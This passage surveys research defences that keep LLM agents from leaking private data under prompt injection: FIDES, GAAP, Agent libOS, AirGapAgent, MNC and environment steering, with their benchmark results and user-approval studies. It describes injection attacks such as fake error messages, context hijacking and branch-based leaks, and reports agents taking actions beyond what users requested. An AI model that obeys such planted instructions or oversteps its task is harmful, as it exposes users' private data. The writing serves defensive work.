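Outside a benchmark, nobody has a list of the fields attackers will use, so labels have to come from the services that hold the data or from rules that guess them. FIDES's rule for email is sensible, but the FIDES paper notes that someone may have shared a message more widely than its headers suggest, in which case the rule would block a harmless release. Mistakes about trust are more dangerous. If a service marks a shared document as trusted and a stranger can edit it, the stranger's instructions enter the planner's conversation, and the policy checks will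 treat the resulting calls as the user's own.

The FIDES paper suggests that a system could relabel a document as trusted after a classifier finds no injection in it. That would let the agent complete more tasks, but the security guarantee would depend on the classifier, and attackers have repeatedly fooled such classifiers.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's library for building agents. According to Microsoft's documentation, the library marks content as trusted or untrusted and as public, private or tied to a user's identity, and it checks policies before a sensitive tool runs. These labels are much coarser than a list of named readers. For example, "private" alone can't record that Emma's accountant may see her bank statement but her manager may not.

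## GAAP: asking the user before each new disclosure

FIDES and CaMeL check each recipient against a list of permitted readers, which somebody has to write beforehand. Few people have such a list for their passport number or blood test results. GAAP (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy) builds one gradually by asking the user the first time an agent tries to send a particular piece of data to a particular recipient.

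GAAP is also designed to rely less on the model than CaMeL, which needs an honest model to write its program from an honest request. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an attacker can read everything sent to the model, choose everything it writes, and run some or all of the services the agent uses. The model's provider, like any other outside party, may receive private data only with the user's permission. Even under these conditions, GAAP is meant to keep private everything the user hasn't agreed to release.

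### Checking in for a flight

Suppose a user asks an agent to check in for tomorrow's flight, and the airline needs a passport number. The user shouldn't type the number into the request, because the request goes straight to the model. GAAP keeps it in a private data store, a database that pairs names such as "passport number" with their values. The model receives the names but not the values, and writes a plan roughly like this:

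```
1. booking  = read_file("booking.txt")
2. passport = look_up("passport number")
3. result   = airline.check_in(booking, passport)
4. show_user(result)
```

An interpreter made of ordinary code runs the plan. At line 2 it fetches the number and labels it "passport number". At line 3 it works out which labels the call's inputs carry and who would receive the data, then looks up each pair of data item and recipient in a permission database. It lets the call through if the user has allowed every pair, and blocks it if the user has refused any. If a pair has no entry, it pauses and asks the user.

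At the first check-in, GAAP therefore asks the user separately whether the airline may have the contents of booking.txt and whether it may have the passport number. The user can say yes for this occasion only. Otherwise GAAP stores the answer and asks no questions at the next check-in with the same file.

If the store has no passport number yet, the plan can request a new entry and the user fills in the value. The model can see the entry's name, so the user should reject any name that reveals private information, such as the name of a medicine.

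Some tasks, such as working through a to-do list in an email, require the model to read private text before it can plan the next step. A GAAP plan can pass the text back to the model, which then writes another plan. This discloses the text to the model's provider, so it also needs the user's permission. Every call in the new plan carries the labels of whatever the model has read.

### Making the question answerable

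GAAP can't determine from a tool's name who will receive the data. Without more information, it would have to ask the user whether the contents of every file may go to anyone the mail service can reach, and no user could sensibly agree.

GAAP can ask the user a narrower question when it has annotations, which are short descriptions of which argument of a call identifies the recipient and which inputs the service might return later. With annotations for the file system and the mail service, for example, it can ask whether feedback.txt may go to one named address. Stanley and colleagues wrote annotations for ten servers, and each took minutes. They hope volunteers will build a public library of annotations, which users could inspect before relying on it.

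### A passport number that comes back

A week after the flight, the user asks the agent to email the travel details to a colleague. The agent fetches the booking from the airline, whose reply includes the passport number. This time the plan doesn't read from the private data store, so a system that tracked data only within one task would have no basis for linking the reply to the passport.

GAAP keeps a disclosure log, which records each item it has released, the recipient, the time and the tool call. The log shows that the airline has the passport number. According to the airline's annotation, a booking request can return the passenger's name and passport number, but never the account password. GAAP therefore labels the reply "passport number" and asks the user whether the colleague may have it. It would ask even if this reply contained only a departure gate, because the label depends on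 what the airline could return.

The log also covers files. If one task writes a Social Security number into a document, a later task that reads the document gets text with that label.

Data that the user gave the airline without going through GAAP won't be in the log. The airline's reply still carries a label for the request itself, so GAAP asks the user before forwarding the reply. But the prompt names only the airline's booking data, and a user who forgets that this includes a passport number may well say yes.

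### Why a refusal is sensitive

One attack by Stanley and colleagues leaks private data through the agent's choice of action. The attacker hides instructions for the agent to make one call if the user has diabetes and a different call otherwise, so anyone who can see which call it made learns whether the user has diabetes.

GAAP analyses the plan to find where the two branches rejoin. When the interpreter reaches the condition, it puts the diabetes label on every instruction in both branches before they rejoin. Either call then needs permission to disclose the diagnosis. This should also close the gap that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL's handling of skipped assignments.

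A refusal could leak information in the same way. A hostile plan might try to send a medical record to an employer's website, then contact the attacker's server only if GAAP blocked the first call. The attacker would learn that the user didn't want the employer to see the record. To prevent this, GAAP lets the plan continue after a refusal and gives the resulting error a private label, so any later call that depends on the error also needs permission. CaMeL's retry loop, which can react to each block, lacks this protection.

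### Seven attacks on twenty tasks

AgentDojo was unsuitable for testing GAAP's privacy protection, because its requests contain private data and it doesn't specify who may receive what. Stanley and colleagues put together their own suite of 20 tasks with 48 tools, including ordering food, filling in a tax form and emailing a packing list. They combined each task with seven attacks:

- Three put malicious text in a file the agent reads. One imitates an error message and tells the agent to send a list of all the user's files to a stranger.
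- One hides in a list of discount offers and asks for the user's username.
- Three plant instructions earlier in the conversation. One tells the agent to use the Social Security number wherever it needs the phone number.

That makes 140 combinations, but Stanley and colleagues estimate that the attack could apply in only 64 of them. The discount attack, for instance, requires a purchase, and only two of the tasks involve one.

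None of the seven types of attack succeeded against GAAP. All seven succeeded against an unprotected agent on at least some tasks. Five succeeded against a defense in which a second model judged each call, and five succeeded against Conseca, which has an isolated model write rules from trusted information. The comparison is slightly unfair to Conseca because three of the attacks corrupt the conversation, which Conseca is designed to trust. But attacks hidden in files also succeeded against it.

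GAAP's result of zero depended on correct answers to its questions. Stanley and colleagues prepared most of the answers in advance and gave the rest by hand, so the test in effect included a user who knew what each task should disclose. In the Social Security attack, GAAP labels the number with the name the plan used to look it up, so the user is asked about a Social Security number when the task calls for a phone number. An attentive user would refuse, but a user who approves questions without reading them would allow the disclosure.

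### Utility, money and time

Stanley and colleagues measured utility on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, assuming that the user approved every disclosure. On AgentDojo, GAAP completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent, and CaMeL completed fewer than either. On AgentDyn's longer workflows, GAAP did about 10% worse than the unprotected agent. They didn't run CaMeL on AgentDyn because its developers had already reported a score of 0% for CaMeL. On the 20-task suite, Conseca completed as many tasks as the unprotected agent, the judge completed one fewer, and GAAP completed two fewer.

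The AgentDojo comparison is slightly uneven because GAAP and CaMeL ran on different models. GAAP used GPT-5.6-Sol, while CaMeL used the older GPT-5 because it did much worse with the newer model. Stanley and colleagues also left CaMeL out of the attack tests, since it would have needed the private data in the request and a fixed policy for sharing it.

Many of GAAP's failures came from writing instructions too early. In one shopping task, the plan barred the model from repeating the checkout step, presumably to avoid a duplicate order. The shop then required a one-time code and a second checkout attempt, which the agent never made.

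Planning ahead is also expensive, because the model writes out branches that never run. Across the 157 tasks in the two benchmarks, GAAP cost 2.9 times as much as the unprotected agent, about 51 cents per task instead of 18. It averaged 188 seconds per task, 6.7 times the unprotected agent's 28.

### How often GAAP interrupts

Stanley and colleagues counted interruptions across 100 tasks, the original 20 and 80 variations written by a language model. GAAP asked the user an average of 1.5 questions per task, and would have asked 3.8 without stored permissions. About half of the questions were about sharing data with the model's provider, so a user who trusted the provider, or ran a model at home, could avoid many of them.

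Users face more questions than average at the start. One early task needed 57 approvals without stored permissions. Storing the answers cut this to seven, because the same pairs came up repeatedly within the task. The saving over many tasks also depends on repetition, which was common in this set because four-fifths of the tasks were variations of the rest. Someone who used the agent for something new every day would face more questions.

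Users received only 0.2 questions per task with Conseca because a model classified many disclosures as safe. The attack results suggest that some of those classifications were wrong.

### What the guarantee leaves out

GAAP doesn't protect anything the user types into the request. Stanley and colleagues therefore want people to write "given my age, am I eligible to vote?" and let the agent look up the date of birth, a habit users would have to learn. This advice conflicts with AgentCap, which accepts a payee's account number most readily when the user has typed it. A system that combined the two would need another trusted source for the number, which might be GAAP's private data store.

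GAAP also doesn't protect integrity. If hidden text causes the agent to pay an attacker, the payment may involve no new disclosure, because the bank already has the user's details and the attacker's account number isn't one of the user's secrets. If the annotation names the bank as the recipient, GAAP will let the payment through without asking the user. An approval step like SUDP's would at least show the user the payee and the amount. Stanley and colleagues suggest combining GAAP with systems that control which actions an agent takes.

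GAAP's protection also depends on accurate annotations, which can go out of date, as Zhou and Zhang's effect contracts can. If an airline starts returning passwords but its annotation still says it never does, GAAP won't put the password label on the reply. A missing annotation is safer than a wrong one, because GAAP then makes the most cautious assumption, but users are again asked questions they can't answer.

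A stored permission may be broader than the user expects. It doesn't end with the task, so once the user lets the airline have the passport number, an agent can send it there again for any reason. Permission to share a file is tied to the file's name. If the user allows notes.txt to go to a colleague and later types a password into it, GAAP has no record of the change and will send the new version without asking. The permission also covers the entire file, even when the task needs only one line.

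GAAP's control ends at the first recipient. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) describes a user whose assistant has a software travel agent arrange a trip. The travel agent passes the user's name and dates to a hotel's agent and a booking system. Under GAAP, the user would have approved only the transfer to the travel agent.

### How well people answer

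GAAP enforces the user's answers exactly, so its protection in practice is only as good as those answers. Recent studies of how people answer similar questions are discouraging.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of travel and errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group of 34 had to approve or deny every action, and they approved 40% of the excessive ones. Some of the excessive actions were fairly harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 allowed. Without the phone call, the rate is 32%. Twelve people let the agent read their bank transactions, and twelve let it read their private messages.

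Those prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, so GAAP's questions probably wouldn't do much better just by being clear. But the money and messages weren't real, and people may take more care with their own. Participants also had only 18 decisions to make and spent about eight seconds on each. At that pace, the task with 57 approvals would have taken seven and a half minutes of clicking.

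Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, studied data sharing with 205 participants. The researchers warned everyone that the agent might request data it didn't need, and sometimes had it do so. When participants mistakenly thought the extra data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. In 30% of these cases they chose "always share", which in GAAP would have turned one mistake into a standing permission. Participants were more careful with some kinds of data, and often withheld Social Security numbers even from services that needed them.

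Experience doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners who use agents, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Only 48% said they read the requests carefully, while 34% said they skim them and 21% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Salerno and colleagues also cite a finding that users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 93% of its permission requests. That figure is hard to interpret alone, since most of the requests may have deserved approval.

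Some people stop answering permission questions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. GAAP's questions avoid this second problem, because "may the airline have your passport number?" is much easier to judge than a line of code, but they could still lead people to switch on automatic approval.

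### Fewer questions, or someone else to answer them

GAAP reduces the number of prompts by remembering the user's answers, which assumes that a yes reflects a lasting preference. Salerno and colleagues advise against assuming this even after repeated approvals, because people who are tired of prompts also approve repeatedly. Yan suggests that the system detect repeated approvals for one recipient and propose a rule for the user to confirm. GAAP could similarly treat the first yes as temporary and offer to store the answer after the second or third.

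Setting rules in advance seems to work less well. Another 35 of Yan's participants chose a standing rule for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked fewer excessive actions than the group that decided everything case by case. But the categories were very broad, and it should be easier to commit to a rule about one item and one recipient, particularly when the question has just come up in a real task.

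Kochar and colleagues argue that case-by-case consent asks too much of people, because nobody can weigh the consequences of every disclosure to every company. They would make data minimisation the default, so that an agent uses only the data the task needs and exceptions require informed consent. GAAP has no such default. It records whether the airline may have the user's date of birth, but doesn't check whether check-in requires it. A task-scoped limit on which items a plan may look up would reduce disclosures and questions to the user, but under GAAP's assumptions the planning model couldn't set that limit.

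Software could also predict the user's answer. Wu and colleagues trained a system on each person's earlier decisions and those of similar people. It matched the person's actual choice 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% when it was confident. With no history for that person, its accuracy was 66.9%. Stanley and colleagues mention personalised predictions as a way to ease the burden on GAAP's users, but acknowledge that GAAP would then lose its deterministic guarantee.

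At 1.5 questions per task, a predictor answering for the user with 85% accuracy would give about 22 wrong answers in 100 tasks. Some would be needless refusals, which the user could correct, but others would release data that nobody can take back. A predictor that learns from people's choices will also learn their habit of oversharing, and matching that habit will raise its accuracy score. If the predictor could only refuse, the guarantee would hold, since no data could leave without the user's approval, but the user would still have to answer every question that the predictor didn't refuse.

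## Agent libOS and MNC: releases limited to a stated recipient and content

In GAAP, permission to send notes.txt to a colleague covers whatever the file contains when the agent sends it. Agent libOS is stricter with sensitive data. It asks the user to approve a specific message to a specific recipient, then allows exactly that message to be sent once. Minimum-Necessary Communication (MNC) addresses the earlier decision of what the message should contain, then limits what other agents in the system can do with the message.

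### A ceiling for each task

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime, the software layer an agent runs on, for agents that change as they work. Such an agent may load new Skills, write its own tools or start child agents. Zhang's principle is that these changes can widen what the agent asks for, but not what it may do or where its data may go.

The agent's process holds capabilities for particular resources, and some of these may outlast a task. The host (the software and staff that run the system) can also write a Task Authority Manifest, which limits what the current task may do. The agent may then perform only operations that both its capabilities and the manifest permit.

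Suppose an assistant has a standing capability to send mail because it answers routine messages every morning. In the afternoon, the user asks it to summarise some newsletters. If the manifest for that task doesn't include sending mail, the assistant can't use the capability until the task ends. Listing an action in the manifest also doesn't give the assistant a capability it lacks, and a child agent gets the same limits or tighter ones.

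The ceiling exists only if the host writes a manifest. Without one, Agent libOS records the permissions the agent had at launch, but the host can still add more later. A careless manifest author could easily confuse an empty list of permitted outside effects, which forbids them all, with an omitted list, which adds no restriction.

### One message, one recipient, one use

Sensitive data also has to pass a separate check before it leaves. Agent libOS labels data with its sensitivity and integrity, and the host keeps a registry of sinks (places data can be sent) and the highest sensitivity each may receive. The model can't declare an address trusted. By default, an unregistered sink may receive only data of normal sensitivity, even if a person approves more. For some registered sinks, a person can approve a single release of more sensitive data, limited to a stated recipient and content.

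In the contract example, the host would first register Alice's address as a sink that may receive confidential data with approval. The agent writes the summary, and the user reads and approves it. If the hidden text then gets the agent to ask to release the full contract to the stranger, the system refuses without asking the user, because the stranger's address isn't registered.

The release for Alice covers one process and one operation. It also records the sink, a hash of the text, the versions of the source files, their labels, the manifest, the state of the registry and a deadline. The system checks these details again just before sending, so many changes after approval make the release void:

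| Change after approval | Why the release no longer works |
|---|---|
| The agent edits a sentence in the summary | The text has a different hash |
| The agent replaces Alice with Bob | The sink is different |
| Someone revises the contract | The source has a new version |
| A helper tries to send the summary | The release belongs to another process and can't be passed on |
| The host edits the manifest or the registry | The manifest's hash or the registry's version number has changed |
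| The agent sends the summary a second time | The first message used up the release |

If the contract is revised after the user approves the summary, a macaroon that names Alice and contains the summary's hash would still work, because the recipient and the summary are the same. But the summary might now give Alice an outdated price. Agent libOS would ask the user to approve the summary again.

This strictness has drawbacks. The registry's version number changes with every edit, so adding an unrelated recipient would presumably void any release still waiting. If the mail service doesn't reply, the system treats the release as used and doesn't retry automatically. This avoids duplicate messages, but the user may have to find out whether Alice received the original.

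A release doesn't change any labels. The summary remains confidential, so sending it to Alice's colleague the next day needs another approval. A release also can't serve as an endorsement. If the host has set a minimum integrity for an operation, the user's approval can't waive it.

### Why a classifier may object but not approve

Agent libOS includes a component, off by default, in which a model assesses approval requests. The model can flag concerns from a fixed list, but its output has no general field for "allow" or "deny". A concern can prevent automatic approval or send the request to a person, but it can't permanently block the request. Automatic approval is available only for a fixed set of low-risk operations that read or compare data, so a sensitive release always needs a person's approval.

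Zhang treats the model's findings as fallible evidence. If hidden text in the contract causes the classifier to label a message harmless, the message still needs all the same approvals. If the classifier raises a false alarm, someone has to review the request, but the task can continue. A classifier that could approve releases would be a much better target for attackers.

### What Zhang tested and what Zhang doesn't claim

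Zhang first ran 33 scripted tasks, with no language model making decisions. Agent libOS passed all of them. None of the 119 effects it allowed was unauthorised, and it refused no legitimate action. Three simpler designs, one of which asked for confirmation before tool calls, each allowed 20 unauthorised effects. Zhang kept these designs simple to isolate the missing checks, so they don't represent commercial products.

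Zhang also removed some protections one at a time. Removing the separation between processes' memory let two unauthorised effects through, and removing the narrowing of a copied process's authority let one through. Removing approval at the point of the operation let none through, presumably because other checks caught the same attempts. Zhang didn't test a version without exact releases, so the results don't show how much those releases contribute.

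In tests with a real model, Agent libOS met all the safety and utility criteria in all 12 runs. The runs covered four kinds of work, two of which included injected instructions. Even if the runs were independent, this result would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 22%. Zhang didn't use AgentDojo, so there is no attack success rate to compare with those of other designs.

Zhang acknowledges that an injection can still change the agent's plan and lead it to do something harmful that the manifest permits. Agent libOS has no noninterference theorem like LLMbda's. It also isn't a sandbox, so an authorised shell command or a tool server running on the host's computer could bypass its checks and send data. An administrator can alter its records, and Agent libOS can't undo effects outside the system.

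The person who approves a release belongs to the trusted computing base. If hidden text gets the model to include the company's lowest acceptable price in the summary, and the user approves without noticing, Agent libOS will send Alice that exact summary. Yan's study of approvals suggests that this could happen often. Preventing the agent from putting the price in the summary would help.

### AirGapAgent: choosing the data before the conversation

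*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) traces the idea of building data minimisation into software to "Hippocratic databases", which attach a purpose and the owner's consent to data and check both whenever someone accesses it. AirGapAgent applied data minimisation to language-model agents in 2024.

In *AirGapAgent*, Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues (2024) consider an agent that knows a lot about its user and talks to an outside party, such as a restaurant taking a booking. The restaurant needs a name and perhaps a phone number. In one attack, the restaurant claims that aliens have invaded and will attack Earth unless the agent reveals the user's age. They call this context hijacking because the attacker invents a situation in which sharing the data would seem appropriate.

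AirGapAgent uses two models. The first, called the minimiser, sees the task t and the user's data U, and selects the data the task needs:

U_min = M(t, U)

The second model talks to the restaurant and has only U_min. The restaurant's messages never reach the minimiser, so they cannot influence the selection. If the restaurant needs something else for a good reason, the agent can ask the user.

With Gemini Ultra, context hijacking reduced the share of private items that an ordinary agent protected from 94% to 45%, while AirGapAgent protected 97%. The models tested are old, and current ones might resist this attack, but AirGapAgent's second model can't reveal data it doesn't have. AirGapAgent was somewhat less useful, however. Without an attack, it shared 89% of the information the tasks called for, compared with 99% for the ordinary agent.

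The minimiser can still choose badly, and Bagdasarian and colleagues acknowledge that using a language model provides no formal guarantee. The minimiser also needs a precise task description. When they gave it only a general area, such as "health", instead of the specific task, average protection fell from 97% to 69%.

### MNC: the least revealing message that will do

Choosing the right data still leaves the question of how much of it to pass on, particularly when several agents work together. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) tested 1,000 scenarios in which agents had far more private data than they needed. Messages between agents leaked data in 68.8% of runs, compared with 27.2% for final answers. They count any unnecessary sharing as a leak, even within one system, because other agents' logs and memory give an attacker more places to find the data.

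Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *MNC*, give the example of a scheduling agent that knows when a user is unavailable and why. The agent coordinating the meeting needs only a time that works. Deleting the word "medical" may not be enough, because a pattern of missed mornings can reveal the reason by itself. MNC therefore chooses among different messages instead of editing one:

1. The application generates a short list of candidates. These might be a full explanation, a redacted summary, "Wednesday at 3 works", and a note that the task is complete.
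2. A validator removes any message that contains forbidden fields or doesn't give the recipient enough to do its job. The completion note fails if the coordinator still needs a time.
3. A risk function scores the remaining messages, and MNC sends the one with the lowest score.

In symbols, MNC chooses

d* = argmin R(d; H, Z), subject to valid(d) = 1 and need(d, p, r) = 1

Here, d is a candidate message, H is the history of earlier disclosures, and Z is what the recipient already knows from public information. The validator checks that the message is permitted and that it is sufficient for recipient r and purpose p. The risk function R can use fixed rules, broad classes of disclosure or a trained model.

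"Minimum" means the minimum among the messages the application offers. If it offers only a full explanation and a clumsy redaction, MNC can't write "Wednesday at 3 works" itself. When no message on the list is both sufficient and safe enough, MNC can pass the private calculation to a trusted broker, ask the user, or send nothing.

### Limits that stay with the message

Each message carries a record of its purpose, recipient, permitted fields and lifetime. The record also specifies any other places the message may go, including logs, and whether an agent may store it in memory. A reference monitor checks these limits when an agent forwards, logs or stores the message, and again when an agent reads it back from memory. A message derived from it can only have the same limits or tighter ones, so attenuation applies to data as well as to capabilities. Lahjouji and Colaco describe an older form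 of this idea, "sticky policies", in which usage limits travel with data from one organisation to another.

A version called MNC-L also keeps a running total of risk. Each message costs the amount by which it raises the estimated risk:

cost = max{0, risk(H and d) − risk(H)}

If a message raises the estimate from 0.20 to 0.35, the increase is 0.15. MNC-L limits both the increase from each message and the total across messages. The limit on the total could restrict repeated yes/no answers, which FIDES does not limit, provided the estimator captures what the answers reveal together.

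### What MNC achieved

Xu and colleagues tested MNC on MAGPIE, a benchmark in which agents with private information have to coordinate. They ran 200 scenarios with each of three small models, giving 600 runs per policy. To measure privacy, they had five automated attackers guess a private fact from the public result alone, then again with the agents' internal messages. The table gives the largest gain in accuracy among the five:

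| Policy | Tasks completed | Attacker's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 37.3% | 32.6 points |
| Rewrite messages to remove private meaning | 32.5% | 6.3 points |
| Allow only short receipts | 52.8% | 3.5 points |
| MNC | 56.7% | 3.5 points |
| MNC with a risk budget | 47.3% | 2.6 points |
| MNC with a risk budget and a broker | 37.8% | 1.7 points |

MNC reduced the leak by almost 90%, and the agents completed more tasks than when they shared everything, perhaps because small models work better with short messages. Allowing only short receipts protected the data equally well, so most of the immediate benefit seems to come from sending very little.

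A separate test kept the released text the same and varied only the controls on its later use. The immediate protection was similar with or without MNC's restrictions, because the first recipient learns the same thing from the same words. Agents then tried to forward the text, log it externally, keep it in long-term memory or read it after it had expired. Rewriting alone allowed 99.9% of these forbidden uses, because it has no control over a message once it is sent. MNC allowed 0.4% and still delivered 99.6% of legitimate messages. An ordinary reference monitor allowed 0.8%, so nearly all of the improvement comes from having a monitor at all.

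Raising the risk budget from 0.1 to 1.0 increased the share of completed tasks from 42.1% to 56.7%, but also increased the attacker's gain from 1.2 to 4.8 points. Raising it to 2.0 increased leakage further without increasing task completion.

MNC does less well when the recipient needs evidence drawn from the private data. In 400 cases where a short receipt was often not enough, sharing everything completed 86.5% of tasks but exposed forbidden information in 58.4% of cases. MNC reduced exposure to 4.2% but completed only 68.4% of tasks. Adding the risk budget and the broker raised completion to 80.4% and cut exposure to 1.6%. The broker handled about 42% of the cases, so it would hold a lot of private data and would need strong protection.

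### Limits on individual records

A message can contain only permitted kinds of data and still be wrong. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is asked for Joyce's medical records, can't find them, and returns Jake's. A rule that permits medical records in the reply wouldn't prevent this. The system has to track which record each value came from.

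The system stores the agent's prompts, tool calls and results as rows in database tables. It treats each new tool call or reply as a proposed row and checks it against the rules before the call runs or the user sees the reply. One rule might allow a Social Security number in the reply only if it belongs to the patient the user named. When a check fails, the system sends the agent the rule it broke and the location of acceptable data. The agent then tries again with a database query that specifies the source of each value.

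On AgentLeak, this reduced the attack success rate by an average of 67 percentage points across five models. But AgentLeak did not measure utility in these tests, so a system that blocked every reply would have scored at least as well. A language model wrote the rules from a few examples, and they searched for the exact text of forbidden fields. A rule that looks for "Generalized Anxiety Disorder" would miss "she is being treated for anxiety". El Yagoubi and colleagues found that 82% of the leaks they detected escaped searches for exact markers and known formats because the agents had reworded the information.

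The explanations had a large effect on utility. Compared with no defence, ending the run at the first violation reduced task completion on AgentDyn by 36.2 points, letting the agent continue with a generic warning reduced it by 10.5, and letting it continue with a specific explanation increased it by 6.5. Agents might also complete more tasks under Agent libOS and MNC if each refusal included the reason and what the agent could send instead.

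### Exact text and safe text

Agent libOS gives strong assurance that the text sent is the text the user approved, because an edited summary won't match the approved hash, however it is worded. But a harmful summary also passes the hash check if the user approved it. Because a person reads each sensitive message, Agent libOS can avoid the leak that Tran-Truong and colleagues proved unavoidable for DelegateGuard, but this protection depends on how well that person reviews the message.

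MNC is meant to make the content itself safe, which is what an inattentive user most needs. Its weakness is that the risk function it uses to choose a message, whether fixed rules or a trained estimator, can't guarantee that the message is harmless. Fixed rules are predictable but cover only the messages an application's author foresaw. A trained estimator can handle more, but it can underestimate what a message reveals, and an attacker may learn to exploit its mistakes.

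The two designs would fit together fairly well. MNC could choose the least revealing summary that meets Alice's needs, the user could approve it, and an exact release could ensure that nothing else is sent. Zhang's rule about classifiers suggests still requiring the user's approval even when the risk score is low. Neither paper tests this combination.

Neither design controls what Alice does with the summary after she receives it, so she can forward it to anyone. Agent libOS stops tracking the summary once it reaches her mail server, and MNC can enforce an expiry date only where its monitor checks each use. The user has to rely on Alice's discretion or on a confidentiality agreement with her company.
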